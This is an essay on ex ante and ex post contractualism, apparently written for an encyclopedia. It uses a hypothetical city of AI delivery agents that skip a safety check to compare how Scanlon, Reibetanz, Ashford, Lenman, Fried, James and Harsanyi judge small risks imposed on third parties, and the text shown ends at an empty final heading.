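# Ex ante and ex post contractualism on the risks that loyal AI agents impose on third parties

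## The question and the test of justifiability to each person

Contractualism holds, roughly, that an act is wrong if the person doing it could not justify it to everyone it affects. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon has developed the best-known version since 1982, and the name now usually refers to his. The theory gives fairly clear answers about harms that are certain to happen, but its defenders disagree about risk. When an activity gives each of many people a tiny chance of a serious injury, it is unclear whether anyone can object to more than that chance. The two sides of this dispute are called ex ante and ex post contractualism. The dispute bears on AI agents because they can expose very large numbers of outsiders to small risks while serving the people they work for.

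In an example with illustrative figures, each of the ten million people in a city region has an AI agent that dispatches couriers and delivery vehicles. The agents can follow either of two policies. Under the fast policy, they skip a safety check before each dispatch, and each person gains 5 units of well-being a year. Each person also has a one-in-a-million chance each year of an injury that reduces their well-being by 1,000 units, so the expected number of injuries is about ten a year. Under the checked policy, there are no gains and no injuries. If the injuries are independent, the chance of a year without any under the fast policy is about one in 22,000, so that policy is almost certain to badly hurt somebody in any given year, although nobody can say in advance whom.

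### Agents, principals and outsiders

A loyal AI agent is an AI system that acts for a particular person or organisation, its principal, and gives the principal's interests priority over other people's. Anyone else its actions affect is an outsider, or third party. The usual definition of such systems already includes acting for someone. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, define an advanced assistant as an artificial agent that plans and carries out sequences of actions on a user's behalf, in line with what the user expects. They also hold that assistants should respond to the competing claims of users, developers and society, which is in tension with the priority that loyalty adds.

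The law settles some of these conflicts. In *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2025) suggest as a starting point that an agent should do nothing that would be illegal for its user to do. But if the law does not require the safety check, an agent can skip it and still pass that test, which leaves open whether skipping it is morally wrong.

In the delivery example, everyone is the principal of one agent and an outsider to 9,999,999 others. A principal can tell her agent to run the check, or get a different agent, and she receives the gains. She has no such power over other people's agents, which she neither chose nor instructs. This matters on Scanlon's view of responsibility, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, because people have reason to want what happens to them to depend on how they respond to the options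 they have. Someone who knows that she must collect her theatre tickets by a certain hour, and forgets, has no complaint about missing the play. A pedestrian knocked down by a stranger's courier had no comparable opportunity to avoid being hit.

There is nonetheless an impartial case for agents that take sides. Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, argues that special duties to particular people are general duties to everyone, which a community has divided among its members to make sure they are carried out. If hundreds of bathers all swim out to save one drowning swimmer, they get in each other's way and several may drown, so it is better to appoint a lifeguard. Hospital patients do better when each has a doctor than when every doctor gives each patient a little time, and a defendant does better with one lawyer than with a new one at each hearing. Goodin was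 writing about states and their citizens, but his argument extends naturally to AI, since everyone may be better served if each person has an agent that knows her affairs and pursues them. On this argument, though, pressing one party's claims hard is proper only if everyone has somebody to press theirs. If a clerical error leaves a patient off every doctor's list, all the doctors become responsible for that patient. Similarly, it would be wrong for states to push their own citizens' claims strongly at the expense of refugees who have no state to protect them.

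The delivery example fits this condition poorly because, although everyone has an agent, a pedestrian's own agent has no control over the van that hits her. A defence lawyer, by contrast, can answer the prosecutor in the same courtroom. On Goodin's account, loyalty has no moral force beyond that of the general duties it serves, so one still needs to know what people owe to outsiders when serving principals well puts outsiders at risk. Scanlon's contractualism offers a way to work that out. Scanlon does not discuss AI agents, so applying his test to them is an inference from what he writes about people. The inference does not depend on whether an AI system can do wrong, because the people who build and use the agents choose how they run.

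### Scanlon's test

In his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. The principles are meant to be a basis for "informed, unforced, general agreement" on how people may behave. The test's results depend mostly on what counts as a reasonable rejection.

The test applies directly to principles, and to single acts only through them. A principle is a general claim that certain considerations are good enough reasons for acting in a certain way in a certain kind of situation. In the delivery example, one candidate principle lets people have their agents skip the check when doing so brings everyone a modest gain at a tiny risk to each, and a rival principle forbids this. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, gives two main reasons for starting with principles. The first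 is that small effects add up within one life. A single polluting act may shorten somebody's life by less than a minute, but a great many such acts can take years from the same person. The second is that people want assurance about what others will do. They have reason to want others to stay out of their homes, and a further reason to want to be confident of this, which depends on the principles other people generally accept. Similarly, a resident would hardly notice one unchecked van, but she may care a good deal about living in a city where skipping the check is normal.

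A principle can be reasonably rejected if someone in a given position has sufficient reason to reject it after taking into account the reasons of people in other positions. This involves no voting or bargaining. Scanlon somewhat regrets the name "contractualism" because it suggests that morality rests on an actual or hypothetical agreement, whereas he thinks it rests on facts about what people have reason to accept or reject. A reasonable person withdraws her objection to a principle when she sees that every alternative would burden someone else more heavily than the principle burdens her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts such objections with pain, which doesn't go away when the sufferer learns that someone else's is worse.

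Under the individualist restriction, a person can object to a principle only for personal reasons and on her own behalf. She cannot cite total happiness or the number of other people who share her complaint. She can, however, object to more than a loss of well-being. Someone burdened by a principle that assigns burdens by race has an objection that she would lack if a lottery had given her the same burden, because the racial principle fails to respect her as a person. Similarly, an outsider might object to a principle that let agents give her safety no weight, even in a year when no van came near her.

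The reasons also have to be generic. Contractualists consider standpoints rather than the tastes of the actual residents. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) explains standpoints as the reasons that people in certain circumstances normally have for wanting things, such as bodily integrity or the freedom to pursue personal relationships. Here the relevant standpoints are those of a person on the street and a person waiting for a delivery, so a resident's complaint is no stronger if she is unusually afraid of delivery vans and no weaker if she is reckless.

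The last step is to compare people's complaints. A complaint is a person's own reason for rejecting a principle, and it is as strong as the burden the principle puts on her compared with the alternative. In his early work, Scanlon holds that it is unreasonable to reject a principle because it burdens you if every alternative would burden somebody else much more. Combined with the individualist restriction, this gives what we may call the strongest-complaint rule. Under this rule, we identify the strongest complaint any one person has against each principle, without adding different people's complaints together, and choose the principle for which that complaint is weakest.

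Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, uses a simple case to show how far contractualism departs from utilitarianism, the view that one should always produce the greatest total well-being. Suppose we can either save Ann from a terminal illness or spare some number of other people a mild headache. For a utilitarian, the right choice depends on how many others there are. If Ann's death is as bad as a million headaches, we should let her die to prevent a million and one. A contractualist instead compares Ann's complaint with that of each headache sufferer separately. None of their complaints comes close to hers, so we should save Ann no matter how many others there are. Most people find this the right answer, and it has an attractive rationale, because no one in the second group has anything worse than a headache to complain of.

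The ban on adding up different people's complaints has awkward results in other cases, and Scanlon no longer accepts the strongest-complaint rule as it stands. If a rescuer can reach either one stranger on a rock or several on another, every complaint is equally strong, so the rule gives no reason to save the larger group. In 2025 Scanlon said his mistake had been to weigh an objector's reason against only the strongest reason on the other side. He argued that the lone stranger ought to take account of everyone on the other rock, and that for him their reasons add up in the ordinary way. A father's reasons for going home early add up in the same way when his wife wants help and his daughter wants him to hear her music practice.

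Scanlon keeps the restriction to personal reasons. Many small burdens taken together are nobody's personal reason, so they can strengthen the case against rejecting a principle but can never be the ground for rejecting it. They count only when they are relevant to the decision. He doubts that a stranger's momentary enjoyment is relevant when another person is in great pain, and headaches would presumably be irrelevant to Ann's death too. But he offers no general account of relevance. In the delivery example, about a million people gain 5 units for every person injured, and his revised view leaves open whether gains of that size are relevant to an injury of 1,000. Most of the literature on risk uses the older rule.

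### What the test leaves open about risk

Ann was certain to die without help, but harm is hardly ever certain in real cases. Even someone who points a gun at another person and pulls the trigger is not certain to hurt him, because the gun may misfire or be empty, an example Rüger takes from the legal scholar Barbara Fried. If contractualists considered only certain harms, their theory would apply to almost no real conduct. They would have to leave risks to the utilitarians, who have no difficulty with the delivery example because the fast policy produces 50 million units of gain a year and an expected loss of 10,000.

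A contractualist must know what people's complaints are before comparing them, and the test of justifiability to each person does not settle this for risks. Suppose that a van will hit one particular resident in November. In January, her burden under the fast policy is a one-in-a-million chance of injury, the same as everyone else's, but in December it is the injury itself. Both "a person who runs a very small risk" and "a person whom a van has injured" describe standpoints, and people in each have generic reasons to object. The individualist restriction is compatible with both descriptions, because on either one a single person is objecting on her own behalf. The rule for comparing burdens does not settle the matter either, because it applies only once the size of the burdens is fixed.

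Ex ante contractualists base a person's complaint on her prospects before the outcome is known. They discount the harm by how unlikely she is to suffer it, so each resident's complaint about the risk is a millionth of 1,000 units, or 0.001. Ex post contractualists hold that whoever will be injured has a complaint based on the full 1,000 units, even though no one yet knows who that is.

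## 1982 to 2008: judging risks by the harm to those who suffer it

Scanlon first took the ex post side because of a disagreement with utilitarians that was not initially about risk. His 1982 essay *Contractualism and Utilitarianism* answers an argument, associated with the economist John Harsanyi, that contractualists should become utilitarians. The argument assumes that a moral principle must be acceptable from an impartial standpoint. To judge impartially, you imagine choosing a principle without knowing who you are, with an equal chance of being anyone. A self-interested chooser would pick the principle with the highest average well-being, because it maximizes her own expected well-being.

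In the delivery example, she would pick the fast policy. She has an equal chance of being any of the ten million residents, so she expects to gain 5 units and lose 0.001, a net gain of 4.999 units over the checked policy.

Scanlon agrees that it helps to imagine yourself in other people's positions, since people tend to take their own advantages more seriously than other people's costs. But he thinks Harsanyi's argument gets the order of explanation wrong. If nobody could reasonably reject a principle, you would have reason to accept it whoever you turned out to be, but that is a separate matter from what a self-interested gambler would choose. Suppose that principle A has the highest average but leaves a few people, whom Scanlon calls the Losers, extremely badly off, while under principle E nobody would be nearly as badly off. The Losers seem to have a reasonable complaint against A. Someone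 could rebut it by pointing to an individual who would sacrifice a lot under E, but not by pointing to A's higher average, which may only mean that many people do very slightly better under A while a few do much worse.

The Losers' complaint is strong because their position under A is very bad in absolute terms and would be much better under E. It would weaken if either of these things changed, so Scanlon does not conclude that the worst-off always win. He allows that unusually self-sacrificing Losers might reasonably accept their hardship, but the test is whether it would be reasonable to refuse it.

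Fried's *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* cites this passage as Scanlon's early case for the ex post view. The passage is incomplete as an argument about risk, because Harsanyi's chooser only pretends not to know which place in society he already has, whereas a resident in January does not know whether a van will hit her. Someone could deny that the pretence settles what the Losers must put up with and still think that a tiny chance of injury is a tiny burden.

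In a more relevant part of the 1982 essay, Scanlon says that the agreement must be informed, which rules out agreement based on false beliefs about the consequences of actions, even if those beliefs are reasonable. Suppose a resident accepts the fast policy because she is confident that no van will hit her, and then one does. Her agreement rested on a false belief. Scanlon does not draw this conclusion, and an ex ante contractualist could reply that a resident who puts her chance of injury at one in a million believes nothing false.

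### Probability and care

Scanlon discusses risk directly in *What We Owe to Each Other*, where he considers principles that permit an activity that benefits many people but risks serious harm to some. Someone who is seriously injured has a reason to reject such a principle, and the beneficiaries have a reason to reject a ban. Scanlon says to compare these reasons without considering how likely anyone is to be injured or to benefit. The injured person's reason is therefore her injury, regardless of how likely she was to avoid it.

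Some commentators have read Scanlon's appeal to generic reasons as a move toward ex ante contractualism, presumably because a generic standpoint could be that of a typical person at risk. Fried finds some support for this reading in the text but rejects it. She follows the philosopher Elizabeth Ashford, who argues that on this reading Scanlon would have abandoned, without saying so, a central commitment to judging principles by their actual effects on particular people. Fried thinks generic reasons serve the more practical purpose of sparing us from having to find out what every affected person prefers.

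Scanlon had a substantive reason for refusing to discount harms by their probability. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen (2019) calls it the problem of ex ante rules. A rule might select a tiny minority at random and force them to take part in painful and dangerous medical experiments. Before the draw, the rule may be in everyone's interest, since each person will probably benefit from the research and escape the experiments.

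Suppose, using the delivery figures, that the city region drafted ten residents a year for research that harmed each of them by 1,000 units and benefited everybody by 5 units. Each resident's prospects would be the same as under the fast policy, yet most people would find the experiments monstrous and the unchecked deliveries careless at worst. Ex ante contractualists therefore have to explain the difference by something other than people's prospects. Ex post contractualists can condemn the experiments straight away, but they need to explain why the deliveries are not just as bad.

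Scanlon argues that the probability of harm affects how much care an agent must take but does not weaken the victim's complaint. A man carrying a ladder has to watch both ends in a crowded street but hardly needs to look round in an empty field. If he does hit somebody in the field, her injury is as bad as it would have been in the street, but he may have taken all the care she could ask for. Scanlon adds that people could reasonably reject a principle requiring more than reasonable precautions because it would be "too confining".

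### The unexploded mine

The philosopher Sophia Reibetanz gave the ex post view its main argument in her 1998 paper *Contractualism and Aggregation*. She imagines a village field with one unexploded mine in it. A hundred labourers are about to till the field, and one of them is certain to set off the mine and be seriously injured. You are the only person who can use the mine detector, but you are weak and the weather is bad, so going out will give you pneumonia. The labourer's injury would be ten times as bad as the pneumonia.

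Suppose the pneumonia harms you by 1 unit and the injury harms the labourer by 10. As Suikkanen explains, an ex ante contractualist must multiply the 10 by each labourer's 1% chance of being the victim. Each labourer then has a complaint of 0.1, less than your 1, so you may stay in bed, which seems clearly wrong.

Reibetanz argues that ex ante contractualists wrongly discount a person's complaint because nobody knows who that person will be. We know that somebody will set off the mine. In a sentence that Endörfer quotes, she holds that this person's complaint should reflect "the full magnitude" of what happens to him, whether or not anyone can identify him beforehand. This is plausible, because learning the labourer's name would not make his injury any worse, and it would be strange if you had to get out of bed only once you knew his name.

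The case is weaker evidence for the ex post view than it looks, because utilitarians would send you out too. The expected harm in the field totals 10 units, against 1 unit for you, so people may be reacting mainly to the total rather than to the unnamed labourer's complaint. A better test would be a case in which the total harm favours one option and the single victim's complaint favours the other.

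### The fast policy under the ex post test

The delivery example is such a case. Reibetanz's argument applies only if we know that somebody will be harmed. If the injuries are independent, the chance that all ten million residents get through the year unhurt is 0.999999 raised to the power of ten million, or about one in 22,000, so the chance of at least one injury is about 99.995%.

The size of a person's complaint is how much worse off she is than she would have been under the other policy, a point that Rüger makes about a different case. An injured resident loses 1,000 units but gains the 5 units that everyone gets from faster deliveries, so she ends the year 995 units worse off than under the checked policy. The strongest complaint against the checked policy comes from a resident who would have gained 5 units under the fast policy and escaped injury. Since 995 is far more than 5, the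 ex post test forbids the fast policy.

The result would be the same if skipping the check were worth much more. If everyone gains *g* units from skipping it, the injured resident's complaint is 1,000 − *g*, and an uninjured resident's complaint against the check is *g*. The first is larger as long as *g* is below 500, so the agents would have to run the check even if skipping it gave every resident 499 units a year. The region would then give up almost five billion units to prevent ten injuries that would cause a total loss of 10,000 units.

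The result of the test also depends on the number of people at risk. In a town of 10,000 people with the same policy and the same risk to each, the chance of any injury in a given year is only about 1%, so nobody can say that there will be a victim. Endörfer counts a harm as foreseeable if each of *n* people has a chance of roughly 1 in *n* of suffering it, and he treats this as equivalent to near-certainty that somebody will. But if the risks are independent and the population is large, the chance of at least one victim is only about 63%. He notes that below the threshold even ex post contractualists might discount the harm, though they disagree about how.

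A resident of the town and a resident of the city region can therefore run the same risk for the same gain, even though the ex post test clearly forbids only the city region's policy. This is surprising for a theory that does not allow complaints to be added up. A defender can reply that the larger population only makes it more certain that there will be a victim, and that the risk to other people does not strengthen the victim's complaint.

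A related implication, for risks that are not independent, is harder to defend.

Suppose the agents all share one software fault, which has a one-in-a-million chance each year of injuring everyone in the region. Each resident's risk is the same as before, but in almost every year nobody is injured. An ex post contractualist who discounts harms that probably won't happen would object less to this small chance of ten million injuries than to ten injuries every year.

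### Air travel and ordinary life

In *The demandingness of Scanlon's contractualism*, Ashford (2003) argues that contractualist duties to help people in need are not much less demanding than utilitarian ones in the world as it is now. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she uses contractualist reasoning to derive the Stringent Principle, under which it is wrong not to prevent something very bad from happening to someone, even if doing so requires a great sacrifice, such as giving away most of one's income. She thinks a plausible version of utilitarianism would demand much less in a better world, but contractualism would remain extremely demanding in any world we could realistically bring about.

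Her example of air travel helps show why. Parts occasionally fall off aircraft and injure people on the ground. The risk to any one person is remote, but with enough flights somebody will be hit. That person's complaint is a severe injury, while a passenger's complaint against a ban is that she cannot fly. If we compare the two without discounting the injury for its improbability, air travel has to stop. The same reasoning applies to many ordinary activities that would still be risky if world poverty ended. In a passage that Endörfer quotes, Ashford says it would be "extremely burdensome" to avoid all behaviour that carries any risk, however remote, to people who would not benefit from it.

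Judging risks by the harm to those who suffer it would still permit some risky activities. Ambulances sometimes hit pedestrians, but without ambulances other people would die, and their complaints are at least as strong as the pedestrians'. The principle could rule out risky activities that give many people a moderate benefit, including most travel and commerce.

Ashford's passage concerns people who bear a risk without sharing in the benefit. In the delivery example everyone benefits, which intuitively makes the policy easier to justify. But this hardly affects the ex post test, because the 5-unit benefit only reduces the victim's complaint from 1,000 to 995. Even running the safety check might not satisfy the test. The example stipulates that checked deliveries injure nobody, but real ones sometimes would, and the victim could then object to there being any deliveries. Later writers call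 this sort of result "moral gridlock".

### Whether a ban would be too confining

Scanlon's remark about confinement suggests a possible solution. A person who was not allowed to do anything that might harm someone could do very little with her life. A single person bears this burden, so she can object to it without adding her complaint to other people's.

It does little to justify the fast policy, though. Under the checked policy, a resident still gets her deliveries and forgoes only 5 units a year, which is hardly confining. A defender could consider many activities together. Suppose there are *k* of them, each worth 5 units a year to everyone and each carrying the same one-in-a-million risk to each person, and compare a principle that permits them all with one that forbids them all. Ignoring the small chance that somebody is injured twice, a victim's complaint against permission is 1,000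 − 5*k*, and an uninjured person's complaint against the ban is 5*k*. The two complaints are equal when *k* is 100, so with more than 100 such activities, the general ban is harder to justify than the general permission.

But if we assess the same activities one at a time, the ex post test forbids each of them, and people lose everything that the general permission would have given them. So the argument from confinement, which the philosopher Aaron James criticised in 2012, works only if there is a reason to assess the activities together. Such a reason is hard to find for the delivery agents, because their developers could require the safety check without changing anything else in the city.

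The idea of reasonable precautions faces a similar difficulty, because the fast policy is to skip a precaution. To argue that reasonable care does not require the check, because 5 units is too great a burden for removing a one-in-a-million risk, is to discount the injury by its probability, which Scanlon had ruled out. Without the discount, reasonable care would include any precaution that removed the risk and burdened each person by less than 500 units. Suikkanen notes that Ashford and the philosopher James Lenman criticise Scanlon's appeal to precautions. By 2013 Scanlon had moved to the ex ante side.

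### Lenman on aims and the two perspectives

Lenman (2008), in *Contractualism and risk imposition*, looks for a way to permit ordinary risks without permitting everything that carries the same odds of harm. He thinks contractualists are in some ways well placed to explain why people can reasonably accept a risk of harms that nobody may inflict on them directly. However, it is hard to say what "directly" means. One traditional answer is that intending a harm is worse than merely foreseeing it, but Lenman thinks it is difficult to justify giving intentions that much weight.

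He considers two principles that might help. He finds the first, which he calls the Redistribution Principle, attractive but perhaps somewhat too restrictive. The second, the Aim Consistency Principle, gives moral weight to the aims an action is in principle consistent with, whatever the agent intends. This principle suits AI agents fairly well because one can apply it without settling whether software has intentions.

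Lenman does not discuss AI agents, but the second principle could also distinguish the fast policy from the forced medical experiments. A delivery agent that skips the check could still aim for nobody to get hurt, since an injury does not help the delivery. The experimenters could not have that aim, because their research depends on doing dangerous things to the people they have drafted. This gives a contractualist grounds for treating the two differently even though the odds and the injuries are the same.

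How far this helps depends on whether we assess a single dispatch or the policy for the whole region. A single unchecked dispatch is easy to reconcile with the aim of hurting nobody, because it will almost certainly hurt nobody. The policy is harder to reconcile with that aim, because anyone who had it and knew that about ten people a year would be injured would presumably run a check that imposes a burden of 5 units on each resident.

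Lenman also considers how much weight to give the ex ante and ex post perspectives. It is natural to want both, since an agent can act only on what can be known at the time, and the victim has to live with what happens. In a freak accident the two perspectives differ sharply, and one can say that the driver did nothing wrong while still counting the victim's injury in full. They are much closer with the fast policy, because the people who choose it in January already know that there will almost certainly be victims by December, even if they don't know who.

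## 2012: Fried's dilemma and James's answer

Lenman hoped that contractualists could use the ex ante and ex post perspectives together, but Fried doubts that they can. She considers his example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, kills a child who has run into the road. Lenman wants the driver's conduct to be justifiable to the grieving parents, as long as they make "due allowance" for what the driver could have known. Fried replies that if the parents can object only when the driver took an unreasonable risk given what he knew, their later perspective never changes the verdict. If instead their loss can make reasonable driving wrong, the verdict depends on luck, and the driver can't use it to decide how to drive.

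Fried argues more generally that contractualism either forbids almost everything people do or gives the same answers as cost-benefit analysis, which adds up everyone's expected gains and losses and picks the option with the greatest net gain. The philosopher Aaron James replied the same year. He accepts that the ex post view forbids too much but argues that the ex ante view differs in substance from cost-benefit analysis.

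### Fried's dilemma

Fried sets aside crime, because a society can forbid it without giving up anything it values. She also sets aside what people owe to those they have already injured. That leaves useful but risky activities such as driving, building and flying, which cause most accidental harm.

Fried describes judging principles ex post as letting each person "peek ahead" to see how she will fare under a principle before she accepts or rejects it. Ashford had already argued that this would stop air travel. Fried thinks it would stop nearly every useful activity, because each eventually harms someone who could veto the principle permitting it. Fried traces the idea of this "moral gridlock" to a 1978 paper by the philosopher John Broome.

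If we judge principles ex ante, each person prefers the one that gives her the best prospects. When *n* people face the same risks and expect the same benefits, and a policy's total expected net benefit is *T*, each person's share is *T*/*n*. The policy with the largest total therefore also gives everyone the best prospects. This is why the fast policy in the delivery example is best both by cost-benefit analysis and for every resident's own prospects. Fried allows for ordinary differences in how people feel about risk and about each other, but thinks the results will still be roughly the same.

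Many contractualists try to avoid the dilemma by counting a harm in full if it is certain to happen to a particular person and discounting it otherwise. Fried tests this with a flu vaccine that kills about one in a million of the people who receive it. The same ten million vaccinations can be described as a one-in-a-million risk to each person or as about ten deaths. If near-certainty that somebody will die counts as certainty, almost every large programme is forbidden. If it doesn't, almost every programme is judged by expected values, and the ex post view applies only to the rare cases in which someone knows who will be hurt. Fried calls this a "luxury concession" to people's intuitions against adding up harms.

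Fried makes a related objection about when we ask people to agree. The philosopher Frances Kamm describes a town that lets its ambulances speed because speeding saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills. Kamm thinks the town may do this, but must not arrange in advance for an ambulance to be unable to brake for a pedestrian whenever braking would cause five patients to die. By the time the pedestrian is in front of the ambulance, the arrangement is no longer in her interest, even if it was when the town adopted it.

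Fried agrees that most people react this way, but she questions the reason. The pedestrian can speak for herself both when the town adopts the policy and when she is about to be hit. Contractualists need an argument for preferring her later answer, and their commitment to individual reasons doesn't provide one. Fried suspects that people are responding to how immediate the death is and to the horror of having to cause it knowingly.

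### Unequal risks

The argument that ex ante contractualism matches cost-benefit analysis assumes that people have similar prospects. Fried considers a case where they don't, in which Amish farmers live under a flight path that would be prohibitively expensive to move. The farmers are no more likely than their neighbours to be hit by a falling plane, but they gain little or nothing from air travel, so their expected net benefit may be slightly negative.

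In a less fanciful example, a company wants to put a toxic waste dump next to a poor community, which Fried calls Poorville. Land there is cheap, so the dump would reduce land values less than it would near a rich town. Poorville can therefore be the best site on a cost-benefit analysis, even though its residents would bear most of the risk and get at most an ordinary share of the benefits.

Fried considers three ways to respond to the residents' complaint. One is to build the dump and pay them, but this leaves the decision about the risk to cost-benefit analysis and gives contractualism a role only in deciding compensation. Another is to look at many projects together, since people who lose from one may gain from another. This helps when a person's gains and losses even out over a lifetime, but it is hard to know in advance for whom they won't. Even if we could identify people who should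 expect to lose overall, we would still have to decide which of the many risks in their lives to forbid.

The remaining option is to give the residents a veto, or at least more say than everyone else. Fried has some sympathy for this when the possible harm is severe, the loss to society is manageable and the people at risk are poor. But many large projects concentrate their burdens on some group, so a general veto right would soon bring back gridlock. If the residents get only extra votes, we need a way to decide how many each should have.

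Despite these doubts, Fried concludes that ex ante views that account for an unequal distribution of risk are the only clearly workable and distinctive alternatives contractualists have offered. She objects mainly that these views seldom apply. She thinks most accidents happen to people whose prospects were much like everyone else's, and that we usually either cannot identify the exceptions or can do little with the information.

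### James on what an agent can know

James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, agrees with Fried that the ex post view leads to gridlock. He doesn't think appealing to the burdens of taking care solves the problem. Gathering information and giving up valuable opportunities are real burdens, but on the ex post view a person who dies early still has a much stronger objection than anyone who bears those burdens.

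James argues for the ex ante view on the grounds that moral principles are meant to tell people how to act. Whether someone has complied with a principle should therefore depend on what she was in a position to know, and so should complaints against the principle. A pedestrian can object only to what drivers could expect to happen to someone in her position, and facts that nobody could have known beforehand don't strengthen her objection.

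Two equally careless drivers then act equally wrongly, even if only one of them hits somebody. James accepts this and holds that ex ante contractualists must deny that luck can make an act wrong. They can still say that the person who was hit is the one who was wronged. Her complaint is that the driver could have known that somebody in her situation would probably get hurt.

This changes the result in the case of the farmer under the flight path, which later writers revisit as the case of Jeb. The farmer can now complain only of a tiny risk, not of being killed by a falling plane. With the figures from the delivery example, someone who gets no deliveries but runs a one-in-a-million risk of injury has a complaint of 0.001 units, against 5 units for each person who would lose the faster service, so that person can't veto the fast policy. Comparing complaints also answers part of Fried's worry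 about how many votes to give a disadvantaged group, because it settles how much weight each person's objection gets.

James does ask for extra precautions when the people at risk don't share in the benefits, or when an agent can identify the vulnerable by an "actionable" description, meaning one the agent can use to protect them. One of his examples is adding fluoride to a public water supply. Suppose, to fill in the details, that fluoride slightly improves everyone's teeth but is dangerous to one person in a million because of a hidden sensitivity. If nobody can tell who has it, each resident can only point to the same tiny risk as everyone else. But if the people in danger are those with a certain kidney disease, doctors can warn them and the water company can supply them with bottled water. These patients could reasonably reject a principle that allowed the company to ignore them.

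James doesn't discuss AI, but his reasoning applies to the delivery agents. Suppose their records show that most injuries happen on one road beside a depot. "People who live on the depot road" is then an actionable description, since the agents could run the safety check there and skip it elsewhere. The developers could not weaken the residents' complaint by ignoring the records, because what matters is what they could reasonably have found out. An agent with detailed data might therefore owe outsiders more than a human dispatcher with only a telephone and a street map.

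James can apply the same principle to ambulances that are exempt from traffic rules. Everyone has reason to want the exemption, so a driver can justify creating the danger of speeding. But the exemption doesn't excuse a moment of carelessness. And once a pedestrian is plainly in the ambulance's path, the driver knows much more about what will happen to her than the town knew when it adopted the policy. An ex ante contractualist can therefore require the driver to brake without giving up the earlier permission to speed. This answers Fried's complaint that contractualists choose the moment of agreement arbitrarily, but only for the driver. Kamm's town also wanted to disable the brakes before any pedestrian was in danger, and it is less clear how James could object to that if doing so improved everyone's chances of survival.

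James's treatment of Reibetanz's unexploded mine is less convincing. He suggests treating the case as an easy rescue, in which each labourer's substantial chance of death outweighs your certainty of a mild illness. He doesn't discount each labourer's claim by the probability that he will be the victim. But if a claim based on a one-in-a-hundred chance shouldn't be discounted, James needs to say why one based on a one-in-a-million chance should be. By calling the chance "substantial", he seems to assume a threshold somewhere between the two, where many everyday risks also fall.

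James does better with the forced medical experiments, which have the same odds as the fast policy but seem much worse. He thinks the issue there is how much weight people's interest in controlling their own bodies should have against the lives that the research could save, rather than how likely someone is to be harmed. He allows that this interest might exclude the benefits from consideration altogether. An ordinary delivery doesn't take over anybody's body, so the two policies can differ morally even if they offer everyone the same prospects.

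### Harsanyi's theorems

James also argues that neither of two theorems by Harsanyi supports the conclusion that ex ante contractualism must turn into utilitarianism, though both seem to.

The impartial-observer theorem makes precise the argument that Scanlon rejected in 1982, in which a chooser who might turn out to be anyone picks the highest average well-being. The philosopher Allan Gibbard combined this with Scanlon's test in *Reconciling Our Aims* (2008). Gibbard proposed that it is unreasonable to object to a practice you would have agreed to under fair conditions, and that conditions are fair if you don't know who you will be. Under this proposal, nobody could reasonably object to a practice that maximised average well-being.

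James denies that this is the right way to represent a fair agreement. He cites Broome, who says Harsanyi's argument "makes a philosophically unsupported assumption about the nature of morality". He also draws on John Rawls, whose theory of justice uses a similar veil of ignorance. Rawls thinks a gamble with equal odds is a poor model when people's whole lives are at stake, because we owe those who end up worst off a better explanation than that they would have accepted the gamble.

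Harsanyi's test and the ex ante test give different answers when the risk is concentrated. Suppose that only the 500 people who live on the depot road are at risk, and that each has a 2% chance a year of being injured by unchecked vans. The expected number of injuries is still ten, and everyone still gains 5 units from the fast policy. Harsanyi's chooser doesn't know who she is and has a 500-in-ten-million chance of living on the road, so her expected loss is still 0.001 units and she still picks the fast policy. The ex ante test instead considers each person's prospects given who she is. Someone who lives on the road has an expected loss of 20 units and a gain of 5, which leaves her 15 units worse off than under the checked policy. Her complaint of 15 is stronger than anyone else's complaint of 5 against the checked policy, so the ex ante test forbids the fast policy.

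Harsanyi's aggregation theorem is harder to answer because it needs no veil of ignorance. It assumes that each person's ranking of prospects and the moral ranking both follow expected utility theory. That theory includes a rule called independence, which *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* explains this way: if one prospect is better than another, giving both the same added chance of a third doesn't change which is better. The theorem also assumes the ex ante Pareto principle, that a prospect at least as good for everyone is at least as good overall. Harsanyi derives from these assumptions that the moral ranking must follow a weighted sum of everyone's utilities.

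This looks like a problem for James, since the appeal of his view is that it respects people's prospects. He cites an objection that the economist Peter Diamond made in 1967. Suppose a doctor has one dose of a drug that two patients need equally. She can give it to the patient on the left, or toss a coin. The total is the same whoever gets the dose, so independence implies that tossing the coin is no better than simply giving it to the patient on the left, though many people think the coin toss is fairer.

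If this is right, the moral ranking doesn't have to satisfy independence, and the theorem fails. But the strongest-complaint rule doesn't favour the coin, because the two patients' complaints are equal. The patient on the right loses a half chance of treatment if there is no toss, and the patient on the left loses the same if there is one. A contractualist who prefers the coin has to add that the patient on the right can object to being given no chance at all. James can say this because, like Scanlon, he doesn't think all complaints are about losses of well-being.

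The strongest-complaint rule conflicts with the theorem in another way, which a small example brings out. Suppose that three policies give three people these amounts of expected well-being:

| | Ana | Ben | Cy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Policy Y | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Policy Z | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The strongest-complaint rule ranks X above Y because Ana would lose 3 units under Y, while Ben and Cy would each lose only 2 under X. It ranks Y above Z because Ben would lose 3 under Z, while the others would each lose only 2 under Y. But it ranks Z above X because Cy would lose 4 under X, while the others would each lose only 1 under Z. Expected utility theory rules out such cycles, so anyone who accepts the rule has already rejected one of Harsanyi's assumptions.

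This is less of a problem for contractualists than for utilitarians, because the contractualist test concerns what people can justify to one another given their alternatives and doesn't have to rank every policy from best to worst. But a government choosing among all three policies would need a further rule, which the theory doesn't supply.

The theorems also have a limitation that doesn't depend on contractualism. Harsanyi's framework takes the probabilities as given, while the one economists now treat as standard lets people have their own. Mongin and Pivato (2018) point out that neither theorem extends well to the standard framework, and they think this casts doubt on using the theorems for any purpose. The limitation matters here because real residents would certainly disagree about how dangerous the vans are.

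### Whether contractualism adds anything

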